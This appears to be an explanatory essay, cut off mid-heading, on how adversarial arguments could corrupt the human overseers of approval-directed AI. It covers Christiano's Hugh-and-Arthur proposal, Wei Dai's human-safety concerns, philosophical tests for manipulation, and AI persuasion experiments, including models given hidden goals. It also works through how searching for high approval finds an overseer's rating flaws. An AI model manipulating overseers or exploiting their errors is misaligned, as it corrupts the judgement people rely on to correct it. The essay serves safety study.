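# Human overseers as corruptible systems open to adversarial arguments and inputs

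## When a person's approval is the target: the worry stated

Some proposals would have an AI system do what a particular person, or a group of people, would approve of. Writers on AI safety call that person the overseer. Companies already train chatbots in a loosely similar way, by having people rate or compare answers and adjusting the model towards the answers they prefer. These approaches depend on the overseer's judgement. Besides making ordinary mistakes, people may have judgement that behaves like a trained machine, sound on the kinds of input that shaped it and unreliable on others. If so, a well-chosen argument, temptation or situation could change what the overseer approves of, or even what the overseer values.

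### Hugh and Arthur

The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out the basic proposal in *Approval directed agents*. He imagines a human, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur could handle questions in ordinary language, the question would be roughly this: if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, how good would he call this action on a scale from 0 to 1?

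Hugh seldom has to rate anything, because Arthur predicts the rating he would give. This saves Hugh work and lets him oversee many Arthurs. The hypothetical Hugh can also have more time than the real one, along with assistants and powerful computers, and can judge in much finer detail. If Arthur plays chess, Hugh might rate each choice about which lines of play to explore, rather than only the final move, and the resulting player could be far stronger than Hugh. Without such help, Arthur takes only actions that look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how well Arthur can do.

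Christiano's first reason for preferring this to an AI with a goal of its own is that it commits the designers to very little. If they build a goal-directed system with the wrong goal, a bad theory of decision-making or bad starting assumptions about the world, the system may never correct the error. Arthur's designers can leave such questions open. In an unforeseen situation, Arthur does what Hugh most approves of at the time. If Hugh approves, Arthur can also revise his own design or even replace his overseer.

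The second reason is that approval-direction seems to fail gracefully. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and rates actions after a glance. Arthur then does sloppy work, which somebody soon notices, rather than energetically pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values. A system with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the problem from the people who would fix it.

Christiano listed changes in the overseer's motives among the pitfalls. A person who thought about a question for a very long time might end up with different priorities, or convinced that he was living in a simulation. But Christiano expected a few hours at a desk under normal conditions to be close enough to real life that the person's beliefs and values would not change much. His concern was therefore how long the overseer reflects. The later worry is about the inputs the overseer receives during those hours, and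 it borrows two ideas from machine learning.

### Two ways in which trained systems fail

The first idea is the adversarial example, an input that somebody, or some process, selected because the system gets it wrong. An image classifier f takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label, and it may be right about nearly every ordinary photograph. Yet for many of those photographs x, there is a change d, too small for a person to see, that makes the classifier return a wrong label for x + d, often with high confidence. Random noise of the same size seldom has this effect. Finding d normally takes a search guided by the classifier's own responses, and this selection is the part that matters for people. Adversarial examples also tend to work on networks of other designs, so taking a vote among several networks mostly does not help.

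The second idea is distributional shift, in which a system meets situations unlike the ones it learned from. It involves no search. If a classifier learned from road scenes photographed in daylight, its good record on such scenes is poor evidence of how it will do on the same roads at night under snow. This is dangerous because the system usually gives no sign that anything is wrong. It returns a label in the same format as before, though the label may be close to arbitrary. A shift takes the system far from the data on which it does well, whereas adversarial examples for current networks sit very near that data.

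### Dai's two posts

Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a longtime writer on AI safety. In December 2018 he published two short posts on what he called human safety problems, the human counterparts of the failures that researchers study in AI. Some plans for safe AI started with a team of trusted humans, who would train an AI and add it to the team. Proponents argued that the enlarged team would still be safe and could repeat the step with a stronger AI. Dai objected that nobody had shown the humans were safe to begin with. He also saw an opportunity for AI to support people's moral reflection, and he sketched a hybrid design that would ultimately answer to idealised people in protected surroundings.

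Machine-learning systems have trouble with adversarial examples and with distributional shift in general. In the second post, Dai saw no reason to expect human value functions (whatever in a person judges situations as better or worse) to be free of the same trouble. The rest of the argument depends on this inference, and he drew two problems from it.

The first is that an AI that sincerely tries to help could corrupt the values of the people it serves. Dai described several ways this could happen. People might gain power from AIs faster than they could mature morally, or face situations so unfamiliar that their values would give essentially random answers. AIs could create options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, such as stronger versions of addictive games and social media. In trying to work out what people most like, AIs could in effect be searching for adversarial examples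 against them. And people might ask for help with a moral or philosophical question and get a wrong but extremely persuasive argument. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of this without AI, but he expected AI to make it much worse by bringing such technologies faster than people learned to handle them.

In the discussion of the posts, Dai gave an example of questions that could get "essentially random answers". You are playing a game on a very powerful computer and discover that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does it matter if you save the state first, even if you never intend to resume? What if identical creatures live in other copies of the game that you know will keep running? Most people will have some intuition about each question, but they formed those intuitions through experience that included nothing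 like this case. Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

The second problem is deliberate manipulation. Dai expected a world with many AIs, some serving other owners and some serving nobody. In such a world, each party gains by using its AIs to shift other people's values in its own favour, even where the others lose more than it gains. He thought attackers had the advantage because they can easily measure success, by checking whether the target has accepted the new values or started to act in ways that benefit them. Defenders have no such measure, because nobody knows how to separate manipulation from useful information or honest discussion, and even deciding what should count as corruption is hard. A person could cut off all outside contact, but would then stop learning from anyone else.

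Dai added that the contest also favours people with simple values, because someone certain of what he wants can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind. People who think they may be wrong about ethics have to keep listening, which leaves them open to attack. If that is right, the people many of us would most want as overseers are also the most exposed.

### How strong is the comparison?

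Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, and asked what the analogy with machine learning added. Dai replied with the strongest version of his claim. He had previously thought of human failures as similar to software bugs, which cause bad behaviour in rare edge cases. He now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it.

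The two pictures call for different precautions. If human failures are bugs, a careful overseer on a random day is almost certainly fine, and each fault can be patched as it turns up. If sensible behaviour is an island, nearly any move away from familiar life leads off it, and a powerful AI can be expected to move people in many directions at once. Patching then does little good, because there are more faults than cases anyone has examined.

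Dai reached the second picture by analogy, though, and did not measure where the island ends. A serious objection is that people have slow, explicit reasoning as well as quick reactions, while an image classifier has nothing comparable. Explicit reasoning has let humans do mathematics and live in cities, far from the conditions in which they evolved, without general collapse. It might also let a person notice that something is odd. Dai partly agreed, describing quick intuition and slow reasoning as safety checks on each other, which leave us confused when they disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as when people reason towards a conclusion they already want, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. He thought the checks worked well enough against other humans much of the time, though he cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as failures, and he doubted that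 they would hold against a much stronger optimiser.

People disagree about whether to trust reflection or instinct as the check. One participant in the discussion considered reflection dangerous and instinct the safeguard, because someone may follow a grand theory to the conclusion that a class of people must die to bring on a golden age, and still feel that this is wrong. Dai replied that people learned their gut feelings from a narrow range of cases, which is the argument from distributional shift again. Both seem right about their own examples. The island picture is best treated as a plausible hypothesis that leaves open how large the safe region is, and only evidence about how people respond can settle that.

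### Why an approval target is specially exposed

Corrupted human values would be bad whatever kind of AI people built, but they are worse when approval is the target. Arthur maximises E[R_H(a)], which depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose some input turns Hugh into H′, who rates actions differently for bad reasons. Under Arthur's rule, the best action is now the one that maximises E[R_H′(a)], and Arthur, predicting accurately and choosing faithfully, takes it. Nothing in Arthur has malfunctioned. To detect a fault, he would need to compare the new ratings with some other standard, but the design gives him none, and much of its appeal was that it didn't need one.

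A hospital system might have the fixed goal of minimising errors in dispensing drugs. If a clever argument persuaded the chief pharmacist that errors hardly matter, the system's goal would not change. If its target were instead the pharmacist's approval, anything that changed what the pharmacist approved of would also change the target. However, a fixed goal would also stay the same if it had been wrong from the start, which is the problem Christiano wanted to avoid.

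Hugh's ratings can lead Arthur to take a dangerous action even if Hugh is not corrupt. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to give a very bad rating for crossing when the bridge will collapse and a small penalty for excess caution. This works because Hugh still cares about the car going into the river and can see that his ratings failed to express that. If his values had shifted, he would see no need to change the ratings.

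The same difficulty affects the two advantages that made the proposal attractive. Christiano wrote that Arthur inherits stability or instability from his overseer, and that the overseer grows wiser and better informed but keeps the same values. Dai's posts cast doubt on the assumption that the values stay the same. The second advantage was graceful failure. Christiano expected people to notice a sloppy Arthur quickly unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that hid the mistake, but a corrupted overseer could well approve of them. The plan to build up in stages, with each overseer endorsing a more capable successor, also requires the early overseers to recognise a real improvement. If one of them has gone wrong, the error passes to the next.

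Arthur has no obvious motive to corrupt Hugh. In the version that learns from examples, he takes the action with the highest predicted rating and does not plan ahead to raise his later ratings. Christiano contrasted him with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises its future reward and so has reason to tamper with whoever hands the reward out. Dai's two problems remain, however, because the first can arise without any motive, and in the second someone else's AI has the motive.

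### The trainer and the user

Hugh's judgement shapes Arthur, and Arthur also serves Hugh. Larger schemes separate these jobs. In the discussion of Dai's posts, Christiano distinguished two roles that humans play in iterated distillation and amplification, his plan for building a capable AI in stages. At each stage, a person works with copies of the current AI to answer harder questions than either could alone, a new AI learns to reproduce the answers, and then the cycle repeats.

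In the first role, that of trainer, people supply the judgements from which the AI learns to reason corrigibly, meaning in a way that helps people notice and correct its mistakes. Trainers are needed only because nobody understands such reasoning well enough to write it down, and a good enough theory would replace them. The second role is that of the user. The finished AI tries to help users get what they really want, and that information is encoded, indirectly, only in the users themselves. Christiano pictured the trainer as something like a Google engineer and the user as something like a visitor to Google's home page.

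The protections available for trainers and users differ a good deal. A company can choose its trainers, teach them, limit what they see, and design the process to tolerate the failures that remain. Christiano thought most of those failures could not be removed, and that the process had to cope with them for the AI even to try to do what people want. These protections don't work for users, because a highly trained supervisor cannot stand in for the person whose wishes are in question. For users, he suggested slower measures: researchers could learn more about what corrupts values and build AIs that are better at helping people clarify what they want, and designers of potentially manipulative products could choose safer default settings. The stakes also differ, because an error in the trainers' judgement can enter every copy of the system, while a corrupted user misdirects one AI at a time,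 though there may be a billion users and nobody selected them.

### What Dai holds now

Dai still holds this worry. His November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gathers risks he has spent years trying to make clear to others, including distributional shift as a source of human safety problems, the corrupting effect of power granted by AI, and AI manipulating humans, intentionally or not. He admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about getting all the problems on the list across to decision makers.

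The emphasis has since moved from values to arguments, and to how long a defence would take. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai wrote that defending against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, by which he means understanding what makes philosophical reasoning correct. He expects this to take at least several decades, judging by neighbouring fields such as the philosophy of mathematics, and this is one reason he wants a long pause in AI development. When Fin Moorhouse interviewed him for Forethought's podcast in June 2026, they discussed AI superpersuasion and whether metaphilosophy must be solved before anyone trusts AIs on questions about the long-run future.

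Dai has argued in recent comments that AIs may get better at producing plausible ideas and convincing people of them than at making real philosophical progress, because training needs huge amounts of data or quick, easy feedback, and philosophy offers neither. He sees early signs of this in reports of sycophancy, where a chatbot flatters a user's bad idea. Having the AI lay out all the arguments and letting humans decide does not reassure him. The tree of arguments and counterarguments grows exponentially, philosophers who have read the same part of it already disagree about the conclusion, and an AI with poor judgement about which branches to pursue could overwhelm its readers. He calls it enormously risky to go through the transition to advanced AI in this condition, even with corrigible AIs helping. He has also acknowledged that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, since philosophers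 do not have to wait for experiments, but said he was not sure what this implied.

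## How corruption differs from ordinary persuasion

An overseer would be useless if nothing she heard could change her mind, since most of what she needs to know comes from other people or from machines. A clear account of the risk from adversarial inputs therefore has to distinguish ordinary changes of mind from ones that damage her judgement. Corruption here means a change in an overseer's judgement or values that does not come from better information or better reasoning. People disagree about exactly what this definition excludes.

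Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation, an idea close to corruption, from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) surveys their accounts of manipulation and finds difficulties in all the main ones. AI researchers have borrowed from these accounts and added their own ideas. Together, the philosophers and AI researchers suggest five tests for corruption, and three cases help to judge these tests.

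In one case, a salesman wants an overseer to stop approving AI actions that leave no log, because he sells logging software on commission. He gives her a sound argument, one with true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. She accepts it and rates actions differently from then on.

In another case, the overseer asks a helpful AI whether people living a thousand years from now matter as much as people alive today. The AI sincerely tries to find the truth but gives her an argument that is wrong and extremely persuasive, and her ratings change in this case too.

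The last case is real and came up in the discussion of Dai's posts. The journalist Christopher Hitchens had said waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique. Some people offered to waterboard him to see whether he would change his mind. He accepted, and quickly changed it.

Most people would probably say that the salesman did the overseer no harm, that the AI's honest answer damaged her judgement, and that Hitchens learned something. A good test should therefore classify only the honest answer as corruption.

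### Does the influence bypass reasoning?

Corruption does not seem to require bypassing a person's reasoning, though that is a natural way to distinguish it from legitimate persuasion. Subliminal advertising, as it is popularly (and probably wrongly) imagined, would bypass reasoning. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten tactics that a man called Irving might use on a woman called Tonya, including guilt trips, nagging and threats to sulk. None of them stops Tonya from thinking, so a definition that required manipulation to bypass deliberation completely would exclude all ten.

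Broadening the test for manipulation to cover any non-rational influence would make it include too much. Showing people graphic pictures of the effects of smoking would count as manipulation, and so would dressing up for a job interview or asking someone to imagine being treated the same way. One could reply that appropriate emotions are part of reason, but then someone has to decide which emotional appeals are appropriate, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

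Asking whether an influence bypassed someone's reasoning gives even worse results for an overseer. She followed every step of the AI's honest answer, perhaps for hours, and reached the wrong conclusion through her own reasoning, so by this test the bad argument did not corrupt her. The same test counts Hitchens as corrupted because he was waterboarded and heard no argument. It gets both cases backwards.

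What Hitchens learned from being waterboarded is hard to put into words. He must have already known that it was very unpleasant, since otherwise nobody would think it useful in an interrogation. But if his view rested partly on an estimate of how bad it was, and that estimate was too low because he had only descriptions to go on, then the experience corrected it by giving him better information, which no argument could have supplied.

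Hitchens's experience of being waterboarded may also have been one-sided. If he had spent the same day with the families of people killed by a bomb, his view might have moved in the other direction, and he would have learned something from that too. So the experience probably improved his judgement of waterboarding itself, but it is less clear that it improved his judgement of when, if ever, a government may use it.

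### Is the influence hidden?

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not, and could not easily become, aware of. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction. When a person knows that something is influencing her, they call the influence persuasion if she meaningfully assents and coercion if she does not. Manipulation therefore seems to need some concealment.

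By this test, Hitchens was not manipulated, because he knew what was coming and agreed to it. The honest answer is not manipulative either, because the overseer asked for an argument, got one, and knew that it might change her mind. The salesman is harder to place. He argues openly but may keep quiet about his commission, and Radim Belohrad defends a version of the test on which hiding one's real motives makes influence manipulative. Learning about the commission would give the overseer a good reason to check the premises again and ask what the salesman left out, but it would not make a sound argument unsound.

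There are counterexamples from ordinary life as well. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor the purpose.

Carroll and colleagues also note that concealment is hard to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them makes them more likely to say yes, and even the designers may not understand what the system is doing. It is also unclear what a person must be unaware of for influence to count as covert: that a system is operating at all, how its makers trained it, or how it chooses what to show her. In the honest answer, only the flaw in the argument is hidden, and it is hidden from the AI too. If an unnoticed mistake were enough to make influence covert, we could not distinguish covert influence from honest error.

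### Would it work equally well for a false conclusion?

Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who treats reasons as tools for influencing people, so a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. Both ideas suggest asking whether the overseer would have been just as convinced if the conclusion had been false.

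Probability makes this more precise. Let T mean that the conclusion is true and C that the overseer ends up convinced. By Bayes' rule,

odds of T once she is convinced = odds of T beforehand × P(C | T) / P(C | not T).

Suppose a conclusion has a 50% chance of being true. If an overseer would be convinced 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, her conviction raises that probability to 80%. If a very skilful persuader would convince her 95% of the time when it is true and 90% of the time when it is false, her conviction raises it only to about 51%. She feels at least as sure in the second case, but her conviction is almost no evidence that the conclusion is true.

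The salesman passes a test of his argument, because a sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, but he may fail a test of himself as a source. He would have made a pitch whatever the truth was, and with a worse product he might have had a worse argument that sounded just as good. The honest answer supported a false conclusion by stipulation. But an AI that sincerely looks for the truth and usually finds it is a good source on average, so a process that an overseer is right to trust can still produce a corrupting argument.

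For Hitchens, the answer depends on what he is supposed to have learned. His reaction is good evidence about how bad waterboarding is, because a mild procedure would not have shaken him. But it is little evidence about whether some rare emergency could justify waterboarding, because the experience would have been just as terrible either way.

Of the five tests, this one seems closest to the worry about overseers. It also explains why corruption comes in degrees, since rhetoric, reputation and a confident manner all raise P(C | not T) a little. The test is hard to apply because estimating P(C | not T) requires knowing independently which conclusions are false. That is feasible for errors in dispensing drugs, where an examiner can plant mistakes and see whether the overseer accepts them, but nobody has an independent way to check conclusions about the moral claims of people who do not yet exist.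 Accounts like Gorin's face a related difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because there are many notions of a reason (moral, prudential, objective, subjective) and no agreement about which of them influence ought to track.

### Would the person reject it on learning how it worked?

Another test uses the person's own judgment as the standard. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) proposes calling an AI's statement deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal when people have all the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney wants these conditions to be modest enough that researchers could create them, at least approximately,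 and see what people conclude.

Tarsney doesn't judge influence by whether it leads people to the objectively right belief or action. An AI held to that standard might hide a vaccine's side effects so that people form the justified belief that vaccines are safe, and its developers would end up steering everyone towards the developers' own opinions. His definition also doesn't depend on intentions, which are hard to attribute to a machine. It covers literally true statements too, such as an accurate but endless series of reports about crimes by one ethnic group.

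The salesman does well here because his argument still holds when the overseer goes back over it, though she may be annoyed to learn about the commission. Hitchens also does well because he knew from the start how the experience was meant to work.

For the honest answer, the result depends on what "learning how it worked" includes. If she learns only that the AI was sincere and that she found its argument convincing, she has no reason to reject the argument, but she will reject it if somebody shows her the step where a word changes its meaning. Under Tarsney's conditions, she has all the relevant information, which presumably includes that step if anyone has found it. An argument that could survive long study by well-informed people would pass, though it could still be wrong.

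It also matters when the person gives her verdict on a change. Carroll and colleagues consider asking users of recommendation systems how they would like to spend their time, and also asking them after a change whether they approve of it. The change may have shaped the later answer, since someone whom a cult has thoroughly converted will usually approve of the conversion. Asking only beforehand is also unreliable, because people often resist changes that they are later right to be glad of.

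### Was it selected for its effect?

The last test is where an influence came from. If a person or process searched through many messages and kept the one that moved people most, that message was chosen because it works, and its truth is at best a side effect. Adversarial examples arise this way. The test also covers true statements, such as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about some recent crashes.

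The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour. It could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Accounts that define manipulation as trickery handle this case badly because they require someone to intend the trick. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that unintended manipulation by AI may be a much greater threat than deliberate manipulation. Michael Klenk instead treats manipulation as carelessness, in which the influencer disregards whether the method reveals real reasons to the target.

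Two papers suggest that a persuasive aim matters more than any visible trick. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model instructed to argue for one side shifted people's views considerably, while a model that only gave information had no detectable effect. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Others talked to a version with the same kind of hidden goal but instructions not to deceive, and a control group read cards that favoured one side.

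On questions of public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% for the second. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. In finance and health, the openly manipulative instructions had a larger effect on some measures. But the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict success, so an overseer who watched only for fear, guilt and false urgency would miss much of what was changing her mind.

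The salesman fails this test even though his argument is sound, because he chose it to sell software. That seems a fair reason to be wary of him, but not to reject the argument. Whether the honest answer passes depends on how the AI was trained. The AI was not trying to persuade anyone, but if its developers trained it on people's ratings, the training may have favoured whatever people found convincing. Hitchens's case mostly passes. His challengers hoped to change his mind, but they chose the experience because it was the subject of the dispute.

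Here are the fifteen results together, where "yes" means that the case counts as corruption.

| Test | The salesman | The honest answer | Hitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden | Only his motive | No | No |
| Works as well for a false conclusion | Not this argument | Yes, in this instance | Depends on the question |
| Rejected once understood | No | Only if someone finds the flaw | No |
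| Selected for its effect | Yes | Depends on the training | Mostly no |

The tests about falsehood and later rejection come closest to the intuitive answers (no, yes, no). They are also the only tests that a person can't apply with confidence until they know what is true.

### Corrupting without manipulating

The honest answer corrupts the overseer, yet by most accounts nobody manipulated her. The AI did not set out to trick or pressure her. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early attempt to define manipulation by language models, does not require intent, but it does require that the system's objective reward the behaviour, a condition meant to exclude plain error. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) requires an outcome that favours the AI, its designers or some third party, and here nobody gains. Tarsney's definition is the exception because it depends only on whether the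 statement leads her away from what she would endorse with full information.

Manipulation can also occur without corruption. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He may wrong her a little, but her values don't change and she acts on them better.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation always harms the process, because it undermines a person's ability to deliberate, but it may or may not harm the outcome. An honest but mistaken argument can harm the outcome without harming the process. So even if every AI perfectly obeyed a rule against manipulation, mistaken arguments could still lead an overseer to judge wrongly. The rule would be worth having anyway, and it is easier to write than a rule against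 mistaken arguments.

Pressure works differently because it can change an overseer's ratings without changing her values. If she gives in to nagging or a threat, she may rate an action highly while privately thinking it bad. An approval-directed agent that predicts her ratings will treat that rating as if she meant it.

### Can values be wrong about themselves?

All of this assumes that a person's values can be wrong, and one participant in the discussion of Dai's posts doubted whether that makes sense. On this view, an image classifier can be wrong about the object in a picture, but a person's values have no comparable external standard. If there is an objective morality, AI should probably aim at that instead of individual people's values. If there isn't, each person's values seem to be their own standard, so they can hardly be wrong.

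Dai replied with the island picture, which he did not know how to formalise. If a person's values behave more or less at random away from the island, it seemed wrong to him to treat the random part as what the person really values and have an AI maximise it.

The objector was not satisfied. He expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and if someone later persuaded him to prefer one, it would seem to him that his beliefs about the situations had changed, not his values. He also asked whether any basic value is less arbitrary than another, since a basic value by definition has no further reason behind it.

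Dai had no definitive answer, but he thought people share some intuitions about this. Values that someone learned in familiar situations as a child, or that have a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray hitting the person's brain. A random extrapolation to unfamiliar situations seems more like the cosmic ray. The comparison is persuasive, but childhood is an awkward example because parents and schools choose lessons partly for their effect on the child, and children also absorb prejudices.

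He then conceded part of the objection. He suggested that values apply to our mental models of the world and not directly to the world itself, so in a very alien situation the model may fail rather than the values. He thought ineffective charities might work this way, as adversarial examples for the part of the mind that estimates how much good we are doing. A donor who learns that her charity achieves nothing will agree that she made a mistake by her own standards, without anyone having to settle what morality is. If many apparent failures of value are of this kind, better information can correct them, which helps the overseer. It might not resolve cases like the creatures in Dai's computer game, where a person could know all the facts and still have only a stray intuition to guide them.

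Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, by which he meant badly in the view of idealisations they endorse, versions of themselves who think under conditions they would choose. A person's present verdict can then be wrong, without any appeal to objective morality, because it can differ from the one such a version of her would reach. This standard also fits the Hitchens case, because an idealised Hitchens could choose to undergo waterboarding, rather than only read about it, if he thought the experience would improve his views, and he could wait until he was ready.

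People use the values they already have to decide what conditions would be ideal for thinking. A convert and her former self may each describe such conditions and expect that thinking under them would prove her right. Christiano's standard therefore works well for an overseer whose judgment is mostly sound and who wants to guard against occasional lapses, but much less well once corruption has changed her idea of good thinking.

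Another participant in the discussion argued that if nobody can recognise the inputs that make human values misbehave, there is no hope of solving the problem, and if people can recognise them, their complete values are immune after all. But people often recognise a danger at one time and have to resist it at another. A gambler who knows on Monday how the casino will affect him on Saturday can arrange that Monday for somebody else to hold his money.

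Dai said that he would not want to corrupt people who broadly share his moral outlook. But he might accept manipulating someone whose values were very likely wrong, such as a person who cared only about making the universe as complex as possible, especially if that person were trying to manipulate him. His idea of corruption depends in part on a view about which values are mistaken, and people who disagree with that view could use the same reasoning against him.

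### Is attack easier than defence?

This difficulty is the basis for Dai's claim that attackers have the advantage because only they can easily measure success. Christiano thought the problem was less urgent than Dai did, but agreed that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating values.

An attacker can easily measure how much a persuader changes people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to an AI instructed to persuade them, and the researchers compared them with a control group. A conversation moved opinion 41% more than a written message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Anyone can collect such before-and-after scores within minutes and use them to choose between persuaders.

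The defender has no comparable score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the question of how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, and so it also discusses forms of persuasion that some people regard as neutral or even beneficial. The most effective persuasion also may not look suspicious. In their review of earlier work, Akbulut and colleagues report that in large experiments, models were persuasive mainly because of how many facts their replies contained, and personalisation added little. A filter that removed persuasive material would therefore also remove a lot of information.

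Defenders can, however, measure whether an intervention reduces persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a benefit from a small amount of teaching, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that points out manipulative tactics in a model's replies. But a defence should lower the share of unsound arguments that an overseer accepts without changing the share of sound ones. A person who refuses to listen to anyone accepts neither kind, so a drop in persuasion does not by itself show that people have become better judges. Measuring the two shares separately requires arguments already known to be sound or unsound. Such arguments are available for questions of fact, so defenders can practise there as attackers do, but they are scarce for questions of value, which are the ones Dai was writing about.

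A defender can also check how an argument was produced, without knowing whether it is true. Tarsney proposes "extreme transparency" rules, which would require anyone who publishes AI-written text to disclose the model, the prompt and the full unedited output. Readers could then see whether the prompt told the model to win somebody over. He also proposes defensive systems that annotate an AI's statements with missing context. Disclosure works only when people comply, and it would have revealed nothing wrong with the honest answer, because the prompt was a sincere question.

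An attacker is also in a weaker position than the experiments suggest. The experiments most easily measure stated agreement soon after a conversation, and more than half of the effect of talking to GPT-4o had gone within a month. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on both attitudes and behaviour, but its premise was that nobody could assume the two go together. Results from one country may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that outcomes in India differed from those in Britain and America in 22 of 24 comparisons. Opinions about a policy are also very different from values held since childhood, and an attacker trying to change those values would have to wait months to find out whether an attempt had worked.

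These experiments also report averages over thousands of people, and an average shift of a few points is weak evidence about whether one particular overseer can be moved. Someone trying to corrupt her gets a single noisy result from each attempt, and a clumsy attempt may put her on her guard. Dai's asymmetry is therefore well supported as a claim about measurement on moral and philosophical questions, but much less so as a claim about who would win a contest over one careful person. An accurate model of how she responds would make the attacker's task much easier, because the attacker could try and fail on the model repeatedly without alerting her. An approval-directed agent has to build such a model to do its job.

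## How selecting for approval finds the overseer's errors

An approval-directed agent searches for the action it predicts the overseer will rate highest. Good actions usually get high ratings, but the overseer may also overrate an action, and the agent's search can't distinguish a good action from an overrated one. The harm depends on how hard the agent searches and on what the overseer's largest mistakes look like.

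### Approval as value plus error

Write an action's rating as

U = V + X,

where V is how good the action really is and X is the overseer's error, which is positive when she overrates the action. Suppose her errors average zero. If the agent chose at random, X would also be zero on average. When the agent takes the highest-rated of many candidates, the winner's X is usually positive, because being overrated is one way to win.

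Suppose an action's value V and the overseer's error X are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because they vary equally, the best estimate of an action's value is half its rating. The highest of 1,000 ratings is about 4.6 on average, so the winner is worth about 2.3 and the overseer overrates it by the same amount. With a million candidates, the top rating rises to about 6.9 and the winner's value to about 3.4, so the value and the overestimate both grow. If the overseer's errors had twice the spread, the winner's expected value would be only a fifth of its rating, but searching more would still increase that value.

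### A one-in-a-million flaw

Suppose the overseer rates actions from 0 to 1 and judges almost all of them perfectly, but one action in a million gets a 1 regardless of its merit. It might contain a reasoning error she doesn't notice.

Selection pressure, measured in bits, is how hard a process searches. Picking the best of n candidates applies at most log2(n) bits, so a flaw this rare is about 20 bits away. The chance that n random candidates include at least one flawed one is

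1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

A flawed candidate gets full marks, so one is selected whenever any are present. The chance of this is 0.1% with 1,000 candidates and about 99.995% with ten million. The table assumes that true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both flawed and ordinary candidates.

| Candidates | Bits | Chance of meeting a flawed one | Winner's average rating | Winner's average true value |
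|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.001% | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 9.5% | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 63% | 1.000 | 0.684 |
| 10,000,000 | 23.3 | 99.995% | 1.000 | 0.500 |

True value peaks at around 1,400 candidates and then falls to 0.5, which is what a random choice would give. The ratings never fall, so an overseer who watched only the ratings would think the extra searching had helped or at least done no harm.

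Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem either. An inspector who checked 1,000 random candidates would have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible outputs. The least acceptable output has the highest score, but the system produces it only 2% of the time. Across the system's normal output, higher scores still tend to go with more acceptable outputs, but training the system towards the score makes it produce more of the bad output.

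The risk also accumulates over many small searches. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions, each time taking the best of 1,000 candidates, has a 63% chance of choosing a flawed action at least once, the same as in a single search over a million candidates.

The rate of one in a million is invented, and nobody knows the real rate for any overseer. If it were one in 10³⁰, about 100 bits, random sampling would never find the flaw in practice. But an agent with a good model of its overseer could use her predicted ratings to guide its search, much as a classifier's responses guide the search for adversarial examples.

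### Light and heavy tails

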